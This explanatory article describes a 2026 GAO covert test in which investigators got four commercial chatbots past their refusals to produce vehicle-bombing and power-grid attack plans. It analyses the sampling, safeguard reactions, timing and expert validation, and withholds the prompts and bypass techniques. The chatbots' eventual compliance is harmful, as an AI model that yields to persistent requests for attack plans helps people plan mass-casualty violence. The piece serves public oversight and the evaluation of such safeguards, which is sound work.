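# How GAO covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for attack planning in 2026

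## What GAO is, who asked for the tests and what the report covers

In spring 2026, undercover investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) got workable attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in under 12 hours each. All four chatbots' safeguards reacted, but the investigators got past them.

GAO published the results in *Artificial Intelligence: Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026). Two of the plans were for a bombing meant to cause mass casualties, and two were for an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. GAO considered a plan viable if a person "would likely be able to carry out the actions", as quoted in Lichtenberg (2026), *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks*. The report is dated October 16, 2026, and GAO released it to the public on November 18.

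### The agency and its audits

GAO is the nonpartisan agency that audits and investigates for the US Congress. It usually examines the federal government itself, checking, for example, whether a benefit program pays the right people or whether a regulator's controls work. A Comptroller General runs it, and much of its work begins with a letter from a committee or a member of Congress. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) sent one such letter on March 17 about extremists' use of generative AI, when GAO was already conducting the chatbot audit for a Democratic senator. Both parties use the agency. Republican lawmakers asked for its recent undercover test of health-insurance enrollment, according to Axios' *Obamacare exchanges vulnerable to fraud* (2025).

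The chatbot tests were part of a performance audit, which is a review of how well something works. GAO does its audits under published government auditing standards. In testimony to Congress about the insurance work, *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (Bagdoyan, 2025), GAO director of audits Seto Bagdoyan said the standards require auditors to gather enough appropriate evidence to give a reasonable basis for their findings, "based on our audit objectives". How much evidence is enough therefore depends on the question the auditors set themselves, and they need far less to establish whether something can happen than to measure how often it does.

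### How GAO tests undercover

In a covert test, investigators do not tell the tested party who they are or that they are running a test. They typically invent a person or company that should fail a check, apply or place an order as a real customer would, and record the result at each step. They design the test so that no harm results if the check fails to catch the deception.

The insurance test is a recent and fairly pure example of covert testing. Under the Affordable Care Act, the federal government subsidizes private health insurance for people who meet income and other requirements, and its online marketplace is supposed to verify applicants' identities. GAO made up 20 people and, in October 2024, applied for coverage for four of them, using Social Security numbers that the government had never issued. The marketplace approved all four. It requested supporting documents for some of them,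 but GAO sent none, and coverage began anyway, with the government paying about $2,350 a month in subsidies.

GAO then sought 2025 coverage for all 20, either directly through the government's website or through an insurance agent or broker. The marketplace approved 19, Healthcare Dive reported, and 18 still had coverage that September. The government was paying more than $10,000 a month to cover those 18.

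Bagdoyan told Congress that the results of the covert test were illustrative and "cannot be generalized to the enrollee population", so 18 out of 20 is not an estimate of the rate among real applicants. GAO had designed its applicants to probe the controls, and real applicants are a different mix of people. The test showed that the controls could be beaten. To get some idea of the scale of the problem, GAO searched the marketplace's own records and found, for example, at least 160,000 applications in plan year 2024 with changes that agents or brokers had probably made without authority. GAO had also run similar tests from 2014 through 2016, with broadly similar results, which makes a fluke less likely. Its summary of the chatbot audit lists no comparable search of records.

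GAO's tests of the trade in radioactive material are closer in subject to the chatbot tests because they also concerned terrorism. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires buyers of certain quantities of radioactive material to hold a license. For GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), investigators set up shell companies, forged a license and bought material from two US vendors. They refused the shipments on delivery, and the material went safely back to the senders.

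GAO's public summary mentions only those two purchases. The NRC added that the investigators had tried to place a third order and failed because the license was spotted as a fake. Two successes in three attempts is still alarming for material of this kind, but readers of any covert test should know how many attempts were made. GAO was more forthcoming about an earlier round. *Nuclear Security*, its 2016 report, said that the licensing controls had worked against two of GAO's three fictitious companies and failed against the third.

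The chatbot tests broadly follow this pattern, with two differences. First, GAO tested the products of private companies, which it does not normally audit. Kevin Walsh, GAO's director of IT and cybersecurity, acknowledged this in a video released with the report. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) summarizes his remarks and confirms that the developers did not know about the tests. Second, success was harder to judge. In the older tests, GAO could see for itself whether an insurance policy started or a box of radioactive material arrived. A chatbot only returns text, so GAO needed a second stage in which outside experts judged whether what the text described would work.

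Its usual warning still applies. Walsh said that the chatbot tests were not "a statistically significant sample", as Lichtenberg reports.

### How a chatbot service guards against harmful requests

GAO calls each of the four services a platform, which is a fitting term because the public uses a language model (the program that produces the text) together with filters, account rules and monitoring. A safeguard can be built into any of these parts.

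The model itself is the innermost safeguard. After its initial training on large amounts of text, a language model will continue almost anything a user gives it. Developers therefore train it further, with examples and ratings of its answers, until it declines certain kinds of request. This training can make the model very likely to refuse, but doesn't guarantee it. The company also places filters around the model. These are separate programs that scan the user's prompt, the model's answer or both, and block or delete text they classify as dangerous. A filter may act after an answer has appeared on the screen, so that the user sees the text disappear. Account monitoring is slower but covers more than one exchange. The company looks across a user's conversations for patterns that no single prompt would show, often using automated flags followed by human review, and can warn the user or suspend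 the account.

GAO's investigators encountered all these kinds of reactions. The summary page for GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* lists denied requests, removed information and suspended accounts. These match the layers fairly well, though an outsider cannot always tell whether the model or a filter in front of it refused a request.

All four companies told GAO that they rely on several layers of safeguards, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). Anthropic, which makes Claude, explained its reasoning most explicitly. It builds safeguards "on the assumption that any single protection can be defeated", according to a statement quoted by FedScoop, and counts on the others to catch what one lets through. On this view, individual filters will sometimes fail, and the main concern is a user who gets past every layer. GAO's investigators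 did this, at least as far as a user can see, since they obtained their plans. It is harder to test from outside whether company staff noticed them.

None of these layers lets a chatbot company check a user's intentions against an official record. The insurance marketplace can compare a Social Security number with federal records, and a vendor of radioactive material can ask the regulator whether a license is real. In both of GAO's earlier tests, a better check was available, but nobody had made it or required it. A chatbot company has only the user's words and the account history, and the same question may come from a safety engineer, a novelist or someone planning an attack. Walsh told FedScoop, in effect, that the technology can't yet work out the motive behind a question. That may be too pessimistic about monitoring, which can pick up a good deal from a long conversation, but the difficulty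 of judging motive explains why this kind of control is harder to fix than a paper license.

### Senator Hassan's request

Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat from New Hampshire, asked GAO for the tests. GAO addressed the report to her as Ranking Member of the Joint Economic Committee, the senior minority-party member of a panel drawn from both the House and the Senate. Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027, and Hassan is in line to chair its Homeland Security Committee. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that one of her first hearings there will deal with the risks of AI and ways to make it safer.

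When the report came out, Hassan said that the threat is "no longer theoretical" and that a major attack planned with AI is a matter of time unless Congress acts. The tests support part of this. They are good evidence that these services could produce an attack plan in spring 2026. They don't show how many people would try to get one, or how many of those would go on to act, because only federal investigators took part. Evidence on that point has to come from real cases. ABC News notes that, according to the authorities, gunmen in Florida and in Canada used AI to plan mass shootings. Those cases are stronger evidence that the threat is real than the covert tests are, though the tests show more about what the safeguards let through.

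### The report's objective and contents

GAO's single objective for the audit was to describe how people can use commercially available AI for malicious purposes, in ways that worsen national security risks and cause economic harm. It tested two kinds of attack, which it calls scenarios. The bombing scenario covers national security, and the grid attack scenario covers economic harm.

GAO's objective was to "describe", and four worked examples are a reasonable answer to a request for a description. GAO did not set out to measure how often the safeguards fail, rank the four chatbots, or find out how much a chatbot adds to what a determined person could learn from a library and a search engine. Many of the disputes about the report start when people treat the examples as answers to those questions.

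The term "commercially available" also limited the tests to the services that most people use, which excluded models that anyone can download. GAO left out other kinds of misuse too. The report came out during a week of widespread computer outages, when much of the news about AI was about its role in finding software flaws. Lichtenberg points out that GAO does not cover that subject at all.

The document runs to 61 pages, front matter included. Its table of contents gives this order:

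| Part | Starts on page |
|---|---|
| Letter to Senator Hassan, with the objective | 1 |
| Background on generative AI and on attacks against it | 5 |
| Findings, one platform at a time | 16 |
| Concluding observations | 31 |
| The companies' views and GAO's evaluation of them | 32 |
| Appendix I: objective, scope and methodology | 36 |
| Appendix II: letter from Anthropic (Claude) | 41 |
| Appendix III: letter from Google (Gemini) | 47 |
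| Appendix IV: letter from OpenAI (ChatGPT) | 50 |
| Appendix V: letter from SpaceXAI (Grok) | 54 |
| Appendix VI: GAO contact and staff | 55 |

The findings take up about 15 pages, and the four company letters together take up nearly as many. Within the findings, GAO refers to the chatbots only as Platforms A to D, so that readers cannot tell which one produced which plan. It does not print the prompts or the full plans, and some of the exhibits are re-creations with parts blacked out. This is normal for GAO when the subject is dangerous. In 2022 it kept the details of its radioactive-material purchases for a separate, official-use-only version of the report. This time it offered the companies more information than the public, and shared its findings with those that asked, according to ABC News. The secrecy is easy to defend, but it means outside researchers cannot rerun the sessions or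 check how much of each plan came from the chatbot and how much from the person typing.

GAO made no recommendations, which is unusual after a covert test that succeeded. Its recommendations usually go to a federal agency, which must then report what it did about them, but no agency ran the systems GAO tested. GAO can also raise matters for Congress to consider, but the report's table of contents lists no section for them. Formal recommendations might not have achieved much. After the 2022 purchases, GAO asked the NRC to make vendors verify licenses with the regulator and to make the licenses harder to forge. The NRC agreed with the first recommendation and said it would consider the second. In March 2024 its commissioners announced that they could not reach a decision on the rule that would have required verification, and as of March 2026 GAO still listed both recommendations as open.

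## How GAO chose the scenarios and the chatbots, and when it tested them

Before testing, GAO chose the attack scenarios with experts, chose the chatbots based on usage figures, and randomly assigned the scenarios to the chatbots.

### The two scenarios

GAO chose the scenarios "through discussions with experts", according to the report's summary. It used one for national security and one for economic harm, the fewest that could cover the audit's objective.

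GAO defines the bombing scenario as using AI to facilitate the construction of a bomb, and the grid scenario as using AI to facilitate an attack. The first therefore required a chatbot to help make a working device, while the second mostly required help with planning. The safeguards may also differ, since a company can train its model and tune its filters separately for each subject.

Experts asked for scenarios will presumably suggest attacks they find plausible, so the choice probably leans toward cases where a chatbot could help. The results apply only to these two kinds of attack. Picking two crimes at random from a list would have been more neutral, but it might well have produced crimes that nobody in Congress was worried about.

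Both scenarios also suited GAO's checks. GAO verified the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and worked out with experts which parts it could safely validate. Investigators can visit a location named in a plan, and a specialist can read the rest. A plan for a biological weapon would have been much harder to judge, because checking some of the doubtful steps would require a laboratory. GAO's summary does not give this as a reason for choosing the scenarios, but it must have made the audit easier.

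On its web page for the report, GAO adds that the information the chatbots produced "wasn't new". They combined it into viable plans within hours, rather than weeks or months. The two scenarios therefore tested how well a chatbot finds and organizes existing knowledge, and did not depend on secret or very specialized knowledge.

### The four chatbots

GAO took the four most-used generative AI platforms as of April 2026. Its summary opens with a looser description, "four of the most used", which would have left GAO free to choose among the popular services. The description of the method and the heading of the findings chapter both use the stricter wording, so it is fair to take that as the rule. Under that rule, anyone with the same usage figures would have picked the same four.

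Which chatbots the rule selects depends on whether usage means website visits, monthly app users or messages sent. Assistants built into other products, such as Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI, are especially hard to rank because some of their users never set out to use a chatbot. ChatGPT would probably make the list under any measure, but fourth place could change. In its summary, GAO doesn't give the measure it used or the source of its figures. This hardly matters for the main finding unless GAO tried several rankings and kept the one it liked, and nothing suggests that it did.

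Popularity is a sensible criterion for a report to Congress, because critics could dismiss a bad result from an obscure chatbot more easily than one from services that much of the public already uses. Choosing popular services probably also made the investigators' task harder, since these services tend to come from companies that can pay for safety teams.

A person planning an attack would look for the chatbot that refuses least, and could try several in an evening. GAO's selection was not designed to find that chatbot, and its results don't cover services less popular than the four it tested. But all four provided a plan, so an attacker would not have needed to try others.

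Usage figures identify a service but not the version to test. A chatbot company typically offers several models at once, and free and paid accounts may differ in model, usage limits and moderation. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reports that the investigators posed as ordinary users. SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, noted that GAO had used a paid US account, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026).

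### The random assignment

GAO then "randomly assigned each to a scenario and an alphabetic character". Platforms A and B got the bombing scenario, and Platforms C and D got the grid scenario. GAO's summary doesn't describe how it made the draw. GAO could have put the four names in random order, then given the first two the bombing scenario and the letters A and B, and the other two the grid scenario and the letters C and D. The number of possible results is the same however GAO made the draw.

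To count them, start with the scenarios. Any of the four chatbots can take the first place in the bombing scenario and any of the remaining three can take the second, which gives 4 × 3 = 12 ordered pairs. The order within a pair makes no difference to who is tested on what, so each pair appears twice in that count, and 12 ÷ 2 = 6 splits remain:

| Bombing scenario | Grid scenario |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Claude | Gemini and Grok |
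| ChatGPT and Gemini | Claude and Grok |
| ChatGPT and Grok | Claude and Gemini |
| Claude and Gemini | ChatGPT and Grok |
| Claude and Grok | ChatGPT and Gemini |
| Gemini and Grok | ChatGPT and Claude |

Within each of the 6 splits, there are 2 ways to assign the letters A and B to the two bombing chatbots and 2 ways to assign C and D to the two grid chatbots. That makes 6 × 2 × 2 = 24 ways to match chatbots to letters. In a fair draw all 24 are equally likely, so a reader has a 1 in 24 chance of guessing the full match and a 1 in 2 chance of guessing which scenario Gemini got. If GAO told a company its own letter, there would still be 6 possible arrangements of its three competitors.

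The random draw guards against hand-picking. GAO tested every chatbot it had selected, so pairing chatbots with scenarios was the last step in the set-up where someone could have steered the result. Suppose only two of the four would have refused the bombing requests, and both would have complied with the grid requests. An investigator who knew this could have assigned both to the grid and reported four successes out of four. That pairing is only 1 of the 6 splits a random draw could produce.

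The protection a random draw gives depends on how many chatbots would have resisted. If only one would have resisted the bombing requests, the draw would have missed this half the time. If three would have resisted, no split could have hidden it, because at least one of the three would have had to take the bombing scenario. These examples simplify by assuming that a chatbot always resists or always gives way, when the same one can refuse one day and comply the next. Even so, a result of four out of four is better evidence after a random draw than after a deliberate choice.

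This helps prevent unintentional bias. An investigator who uses one of the chatbots at home and thinks it is lax about some subject might favor a certain pairing without noticing.

### Why the draw can't separate chatbots from scenarios

GAO tested each of the four chatbots on only one of the two scenarios. When results differ between the bombing and grid scenarios, the data can't be used to determine whether the chatbot or the task caused the difference, a problem statisticians call confounding.

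In GAO's results, for example, Platforms A and B each proposed an exact date and time for the attack, whereas Platform D proposed only a season. The task may explain this difference, because an attack meant to kill many people depends on when people gather much more than an attack on equipment does. Or Platform D may give vaguer answers in general, or its safeguards may have removed more of the detail. Testing Platform D on the bombing scenario would have helped to decide between these explanations.

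Random assignment doesn't take care of this with only four chatbots. A drug trial may assign hundreds of patients, enough for the differences between people to roughly even out across the two groups. With two chatbots per scenario, their individual differences can't even out that way. Even the most lopsided outcome proves little. If both chatbots in the bombing scenario had given way faster than both in the grid scenario, luck alone would produce that pattern in 1 of the 6 possible splits. Researchers usually want a pattern that luck would produce less than 1 time in 20, and no result from a two-and-two split can reach that.

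Comparing chatbots within a scenario avoids the problem. Platforms A and B had the same kind of task, so the scenario can't explain a difference between them. But investigators ran the experiment only once with each platform, ABC News reports, so a difference could easily be due to chance.

Separating the effect of the chatbot from the effect of the scenario would require testing every chatbot on both scenarios several times. Five runs of each combination would come to 40 sessions. At GAO's upper limit of 12 hours per plan, that could take up to 480 hours of prompting, compared with less than 48 in GAO's test. Experts would also have to check up to 40 plans instead of four. Ranking the chatbots, which GAO did not attempt, would require at least this much testing.

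### Why GAO withholds the match and the model versions

GAO does not disclose which letter stands for which chatbot, or which model each chatbot was running. ABC News reports that GAO removed this information to prevent misuse of its work. Raw Story reports that GAO withheld the letter assignments and the methods that got past the safeguards to avoid giving would-be attackers a roadmap.

If the table named the chatbots, a person planning a particular attack could choose the one that had already produced a plan for a similar attack. Listing the model versions would help that person further. Companies often keep an older model available for some time after releasing its successor, so the person could use the version number to check whether the model GAO tested was still available.

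As part of this protection, GAO assigned the platform letters at random. If it had assigned them alphabetically or by popularity, readers could easily have decoded the table. GAO prints the companies' replies in alphabetical order, starting with Anthropic, so a reader might assume that the first reply belongs to Platform A, but the order doesn't reveal which company has which letter. People who know the four products well may still recognize one from its behavior, so GAO also had to be careful with its descriptions.

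Withholding which chatbot gave which results may do little for safety. All four chatbots produced a plan, so an attacker who knew which was which would save little more than some trial and error. Withholding the prompts is probably far more important. Without the names, a school can't use the results to choose a chatbot, and a company whose safeguards did comparatively well gets no credit. Mascaro reports that Google told GAO the tests had used earlier models, and without version numbers the public can't judge how much has changed since.

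Another argument for leaving the names out, which neither outlet attributes to GAO, is that they would invite a ranking the test design cannot support. A random draw decided which chatbot was asked about bombs, but headlines would have said that one company's chatbot plans bombings and another's plans only attacks on the power supply.

### When the tests took place

GAO dates the tests to "spring 2026" in its summary and on its web page. The only month it gives there is for the usage figures, which showed that the four platforms were the most used "as of April 2026".

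News outlets differ on the month of the tests. ABC News reports that the random assignment took place in April. Raw Story, citing the news channel MS NOW, reports that GAO tested the chatbots in May. Mascaro, writing for the Associated Press, gives no month for the tests but reports that the whole audit ran from December 2025 to October 2026.

ABC News dates the random assignment to April and Raw Story dates the tests to May. Both could be right, since GAO could have assigned the chatbots in late April and started prompting them in May. But neither date is certain. GAO's summary mentions the usage figures and the random assignment in the same sentence, so ABC News could easily have applied the month of the figures to the assignment, and Raw Story's date is second-hand.

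GAO chose the four most-used platforms as of April and then tested them in what it calls spring, which ends in late June, so the tests can safely be dated only to between April and June 2026. May is the only month that a news report gives for them. It is also the more likely month if the usage figures covered all of April, because GAO could not have had those figures until the month ended. But "as of April" could equally refer to figures that GAO looked up early in the month.

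A few weeks' uncertainty about the test dates matters more here than in most audits because chatbot companies replace their models and adjust their filters several times a year, often without changing the name of the service. Because the versions were withheld, the date is the best clue the public has to what GAO tested. Roughly five to seven months passed between the tests and the public release. According to ABC News, all four companies told GAO that they had taken steps in that time to improve their models and safeguards.

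The last month of that gap was unrelated to the testing. GAO dated the report October 16 and released it 33 days later, on the morning of November 18. It normally lets the member of Congress who requested a report delay its release for up to 30 days, and in this case that period ended on Sunday, November 15. Senator Hassan spoke to reporters on November 17, the day before the release.

| Date | Event | Source |
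|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | The audit begins | Mascaro |
| April 2026 | Date of the usage figures that GAO used to pick the four platforms | GAO |
| April 2026 | GAO randomly assigns the platforms to scenarios | ABC News |
| Spring 2026 | Investigators run the covert tests (in May, according to Raw Story) | GAO; Raw Story |
| October 2026 | The audit ends | Mascaro |
| October 16, 2026 | Date of the report and of the letter to Senator Hassan | GAO |
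| November 17, 2026 | Hassan discusses the findings with reporters | Raw Story |
| November 18, 2026 | GAO releases the report, with a 12-minute recording of Kevin Walsh explaining the work | GAO; GAO |

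## How the test sessions ran, from the first refusals to the finished plans

Even without the prompts, GAO's summary, Kevin Walsh's remarks and news accounts of the full report give a fairly clear outline of the sessions.

### Cover and accounts

Meyer's article describes the investigators as posing as ordinary users, while Lichtenberg's describes them as posing as would-be attackers. In its summary, GAO says only that it submitted prompts, but it uses the phrase "went undercover" in the title of its video.

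Both descriptions can be right. The investigators looked like customers to the company, but they asked for what someone planning an attack would want.

This cover took much less work than the invented applicants and shell companies of GAO's earlier tests. Chatbot companies usually ask new customers for little more than an email address or phone number, plus a payment card for a paid plan. The investigators had hardly any identity checks to pass, so the tests were almost entirely about how the chatbots responded to their prompts.

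Little is known about the accounts GAO used. SpaceXAI mentioned a paid US account, which it says it moderates differently, but that applies only to Grok. A guess based on how these services usually work is that GAO may well have paid for the other three too, because free accounts often limit how many messages a user can send and at least one session probably ran to hundreds of prompts.

### What the investigators asked for

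The results table in GAO's summary best shows what the investigators were looking for. It records whether each chatbot suggested a method, a location and a time for the attack.

The two chatbots given the grid scenario suggested different methods, so the investigators probably left the method open, or at least didn't use the same script with both. If they left it open, the chatbots made some of the planning decisions themselves.

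In its letter to Senator Hassan, GAO defines prompts as questions or descriptions that a user enters "to generate and refine results". Refining describes a long session well, since the user reads an answer and then asks for a correction or more detail. ABC News reported that GAO ran the experiment once per platform, which therefore means one such session, possibly spread over several conversations, rather than a single question.

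### The refusals

All four chatbots refused to help at first, according to Raw Story, which draws partly on MS NOW's reporting. GAO's table alone doesn't establish that every chatbot refused a request, because a single row covers denying requests, removing information and suspending the account. All four platforms have a tick in that row, but any one of the three reactions was enough for a tick.

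Each service refused early requests because either the model or a filter in front of it detected the subject and blocked it, so the results can't be explained by the requests never looking dangerous. GAO then got past the safeguards with what it calls "common safeguard-bypassing techniques", which it has not disclosed.

The best evidence of how much persistence this took comes from Walsh, who said GAO had discussed more than 300 of its prompts with one of the companies, which he did not name. FedScoop reports that, by the company's count, about a third received benign answers, a third refusals and a third redirections toward something less harmful. FedScoop does not make clear whether all of these prompts went to that company's chatbot, but they probably did, since a company would normally have records only of its own service.

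If so, the investigators met roughly 100 refusals and 100 redirections in one session and carried on. Walsh remarked that the company was almost "showing off" its safeguards with these figures. They are respectable if the aim is to handle each prompt well, but GAO was testing whether a user could leave with a plan, and a user who is refused can type another prompt a few seconds later.

The more prompts a user sends, the more likely at least one is to draw out a harmful answer. If each prompt independently has a 1 percent chance of doing so, a user who gives up after 10 prompts has about a 10 percent chance of getting at least one harmful answer (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.10). After 300 prompts, the chance is about 95 percent (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). To lower the 300-prompt figure to about 26 percent, the company would have to cut the failure rate per prompt to a tenth, or 1 in 1,000.

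The 1 percent figure is invented, and real prompts are not independent. A user can improve the odds by learning from each refusal, although needing more than one harmful answer to make a plan lowers them. But the calculation shows how a chatbot can refuse most requests and still fail this kind of test.

The company's three categories don't include harmful answers, although GAO got some from every chatbot. Rounding might explain this. If each category really made up 32 percent of the 300 prompts, the remaining 4 percent would be 12 answers, which could contain much of a plan if they were detailed. Or the company may have classed as benign some answers that GAO considered part of the plan. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without seeing the prompts.

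### Reactions that came after an answer

A refusal comes before the user has learned anything. GAO also lists removing information and suspending accounts as responses, but these can come later, when the user may already have what they wanted.

| Reaction | What the user has by then | Where it occurred | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Nothing new | All four chatbots, at first | Raw Story |
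| Redirection | A less harmful answer | About a third of the prompts that one company sorted | FedScoop |
| Removal of text | Whatever the user read or copied before the text disappeared | One chatbot, in a conversation about the grid | Raw Story |
| Account lock | Everything up to the lock | One chatbot, after it had given the information | Raw Story |

The removal is the hardest of these to interpret. The chatbot erased parts of a conversation about weaknesses in the electrical grid, possibly by mistake. If a filter was designed to do this, it acted only after the text had reached the investigators. The removal wasn't a safeguard if it came from a fault in how the service stores or displays conversations. GAO's finding that all four platforms reacted holds in both cases, because this chatbot had also refused at first.

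Deleting text probably affected GAO less than it would affect other users. Auditors have to keep evidence, so the investigators presumably saved the answers as they went. Someone who relied on the chat history to store a plan could lose part of it.

The account lock came after the chatbot had provided the information. That timing fits account monitoring better than a filter on individual prompts.

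Locking an account late still helps. The user can't ask that account for corrections or the next step, and the company knows it has a dangerous customer and can decide whether to tell the police. Raw Story reports that Hassan wants to require companies to report illegal activity to law enforcement. That would make late detection much more useful against a real attacker, because the attacker still has to carry out the plan after getting it.

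Raw Story mentions only one locked account. GAO gives "suspending accounts" as an example of how safeguards can react, so the plural may not mean that others were locked.

FedScoop quotes Walsh as concluding from the results that the products are "not fully in the control" of the companies that run them. That is a fair conclusion from the answers, but less fair to the company that locked the account. It did use its control, though too late to keep the plan from the investigators.

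### What the investigators had at the end

By the end of the sessions, all four chatbots had suggested a method and a specific location, and all but Platform C had suggested a time. The investigators must therefore have accepted Platform C's plan as finished even though it lacked an element GAO was looking for. GAO doesn't explain in its summary how they decided when to stop.

This affects how to read the time figure. If the investigators stopped as soon as they had something usable, a missing detail may be one they didn't pursue. If they pressed for every detail and Platform C never gave a time, its safeguards may have blocked it, or the chatbot may have been unable to suggest a sensible one.

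The platforms produced visual material as well as text. The exhibits in GAO's report include a re-created timeline from Platform B, a modified image from Platform C and a simulation of a map that Platform D made. Companies often check image requests separately from text, so a user who gets both may have passed more than one set of filters. Experts checked the material for accuracy.

### What "less than 12 hours" means

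GAO says that each platform "took less than 12 hours to generate the attack plans". It adds that someone else might be faster or slower, depending partly on how experienced they are and what they ask about.

The limit applies to each chatbot separately. Raw Story reported that investigators had two plans of each kind "within 12 hours", which could suggest that all four chatbots together took that long.

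In its summary, GAO doesn't say whether the twelve hours were working time or elapsed time. The investigators could have spread twelve hours of work over a week, whereas twelve hours of elapsed time would mean that they entered the first prompt in the morning and had the plan by that evening.

Whether a session took one day or several also matters for judging the safeguards. A session spread over several days gives the company more time to review the account and lock it before the user finishes, whereas a human reviewer may not see a session that ends by evening until the next day. A plan obtained in 12 working hours over a week would therefore reflect worse on account monitoring than one obtained in a single day.

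The prompt count gives a rough check on the 12-hour figure. If one chatbot received 300 prompts in 12 hours, the average was one every 2.4 minutes (720 minutes ÷ 300), including the time to read the answer and write the next prompt. More prompts or fewer hours would mean a faster pace. One person could keep that up, especially as refusals are quick to read, but not with long breaks. So if the 300 prompts all belong to one timed session, the 12 hours make more sense as working time, or as a very busy day. If the prompts were spread evenly over the four chatbots, each received 75, or one every 9.6 minutes, and the 12 hours could be either working time or elapsed time.

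The investigators must have spent most of this time reading, thinking and typing, since a chatbot typically answers in seconds or a few minutes. The user's experience therefore makes a big difference. A beginner might have needed longer, and an expert at getting past safeguards might have needed much less time. GAO had already covered generative AI's susceptibility to attack in an earlier overview of the technology's development, but that doesn't show how experienced these investigators were.

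Twelve hours is also an upper limit, and the summary doesn't give the time for each platform. One chatbot could have produced its plan in two hours and another in eleven. If GAO chose the number after the tests, the slowest session probably came fairly close to the limit, because an agency whose slowest session took five hours would more naturally have written "less than six". If GAO instead set 12 hours as a deadline beforehand, the slowest session could have taken any amount of time under that, but four successes out of four would be a little more impressive because the investigators couldn't have kept trying until they succeeded.

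The timing seems to cover only the work with the chatbots. GAO had chosen the scenarios with experts beforehand, and it checked the plans separately. An attacker would also have to decide whether to trust the plan, and might have no specialist to ask.

According to FedScoop, Hassan used the figure to make a prediction, saying that a terrorist can log on and "in less than 12 hours walk away with a concrete playbook". GAO's investigators did get plans that quickly, however they counted the hours. GAO cautions that the time can vary with the topic and the user's experience, so another user might take an afternoon or several days. GAO's web page contrasts "hours" with "weeks or months", but the tests didn't time anyone doing the same task without a chatbot.

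## How GAO checked whether the plans could work

A chatbot can write a plan that sounds convincing but would fail at the first step, so GAO had to check whether the four plans would work.

### What each plan contained

The table in GAO's summary gives the main elements of each plan. In broad categories, they were:

| | Platform A | Platform B | Platform C | Platform D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of attack | Vehicle bombing | Vehicle bombing | Drone attack on the grid | Firearms attack on the grid |
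| Location | Specific | Specific | Specific | Specific |
| Timing | Exact date and time | Exact date and time | None | Season only |
| Did GAO verify that the information was sufficient for an attack? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Platform C's plan passed the check without any timing, so GAO evidently didn't consider a date essential.

GAO's table also has a row for whether the chatbot provided information that "could be used to perform an attack". Even a street map would meet that standard. The question of sufficiency matters more because it is much harder to satisfy, since the plan has to contain everything that the user doesn't already know. GAO answered yes to both questions for all four chatbots.

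### What GAO means by "viable"

GAO counts a plan as viable if a person would likely be able to carry out its actions, but this definition doesn't specify that person's skills or resources. A retired army engineer could carry out plans that a teenager with no money or workshop couldn't. In its letter to Senator Hassan, GAO warns that AI is empowering "lesser-skilled individuals" by filling gaps in their knowledge, which suggests that it had people more like the teenager in mind.

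"Likely" presumably means more likely than not, though the definition gives no number. A long plan can easily fall short of that even when each step is likely to succeed. Suppose a plan has 10 independent steps that must all succeed. If each has a 95 percent chance, the plan works about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). At 90 percent per step, it works about 35 percent of the time (0.90¹⁰ ≈ 0.35) and no longer counts as viable. For the plan to work more than half the time, each step needs a little over a 93 percent chance.

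Real people can repeat a failed step or change the plan, so the calculation understates their chances. But it shows that an expert can find each step plausible and still be wrong about the whole plan.

The definition also covers only a person's actions, not their results. Someone might carry out every action in a grid plan and cause little economic harm, because grid operators can often route power around damaged equipment. GAO's web page goes further than the definition, describing attacks that "would cause harm to national security and the economy". That claim needs more support for the grid plans than for the bombing plans, since a large bomb that goes off in a city will almost certainly do harm.

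### How investigators and experts did the checking

GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, but doesn't say in its summary which method it used for which parts. Research can confirm that a place exists or that a technical statement matches a published source. Surveillance, which probably includes the site visits that Mascaro reports, can show whether a place looks the way the chatbot described it. GAO needed experts to judge whether a bomb would go off, because the other two methods can't establish that.

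One of the experts was a bomb squad commander at a fire department in a major metropolitan area, ABC News reports. Bomb technicians see devices that amateurs have built, including some that didn't work, so they know better than most people how such plans go wrong. They also have good reason to be cautious, because people may die if they dismiss a plan that works, while calling a useless plan dangerous does little harm. When in doubt, such an expert may lean toward "viable".

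A bomb squad commander has no special knowledge of how damage would affect a city's power supply, so checking the grid plans required someone from a utility or an engineer who studies the grid. GAO probably consulted such a person, but neither its summary nor Mascaro's article identifies one.

GAO doesn't say in its summary whether the experts who judged the plans had also helped choose the scenarios. If they had, their judgment was less independent, because someone who has proposed an attack as a realistic danger will tend to find a plan for it realistic too.

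A blind comparison would have given stronger evidence than interviews, the only method GAO's summary mentions. GAO could have shown each expert a mix of chatbot plans and plans that another specialist had deliberately spoiled, without revealing which was which. If an expert had called the spoiled plans viable too, that expert's verdict on the chatbot plans would have meant little. But this would have required someone to write and share more attack plans, which is a fair reason not to do it.

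### Why nobody could test a whole plan

GAO couldn't fully test the attack plans without carrying out the attacks, so it checked only the parts it could validate safely. Lichtenberg notes that GAO didn't test every step.

GAO's summary does not mention two further tests that are possible in principle. A federal laboratory could build a device from a chatbot's instructions and set it off on a test range. That would be slow and dangerous, and because trained staff would build the device, the result would be little evidence of what an amateur could do alone. For the grid plans, engineers could simulate how the network would respond to the loss of certain equipment.

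Investigators could check the setting of an attack much more directly than the attack itself. They therefore probably relied on expert judgment for the most important questions, including whether an untrained person could make the bomb, whether it would go off, and how much damage an attack on the grid would do.

ABC News mentions a case that gives some idea of how far information is from a working weapon. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that users in Yemen had tried to build missiles with its model and failed. This is weak evidence about whether GAO's plans could work, because missiles are a different kind of project and the users may have failed only because the model refused to help. But unlike a covert test, the case involved people who presumably intended to build a weapon.

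### The errors GAO found

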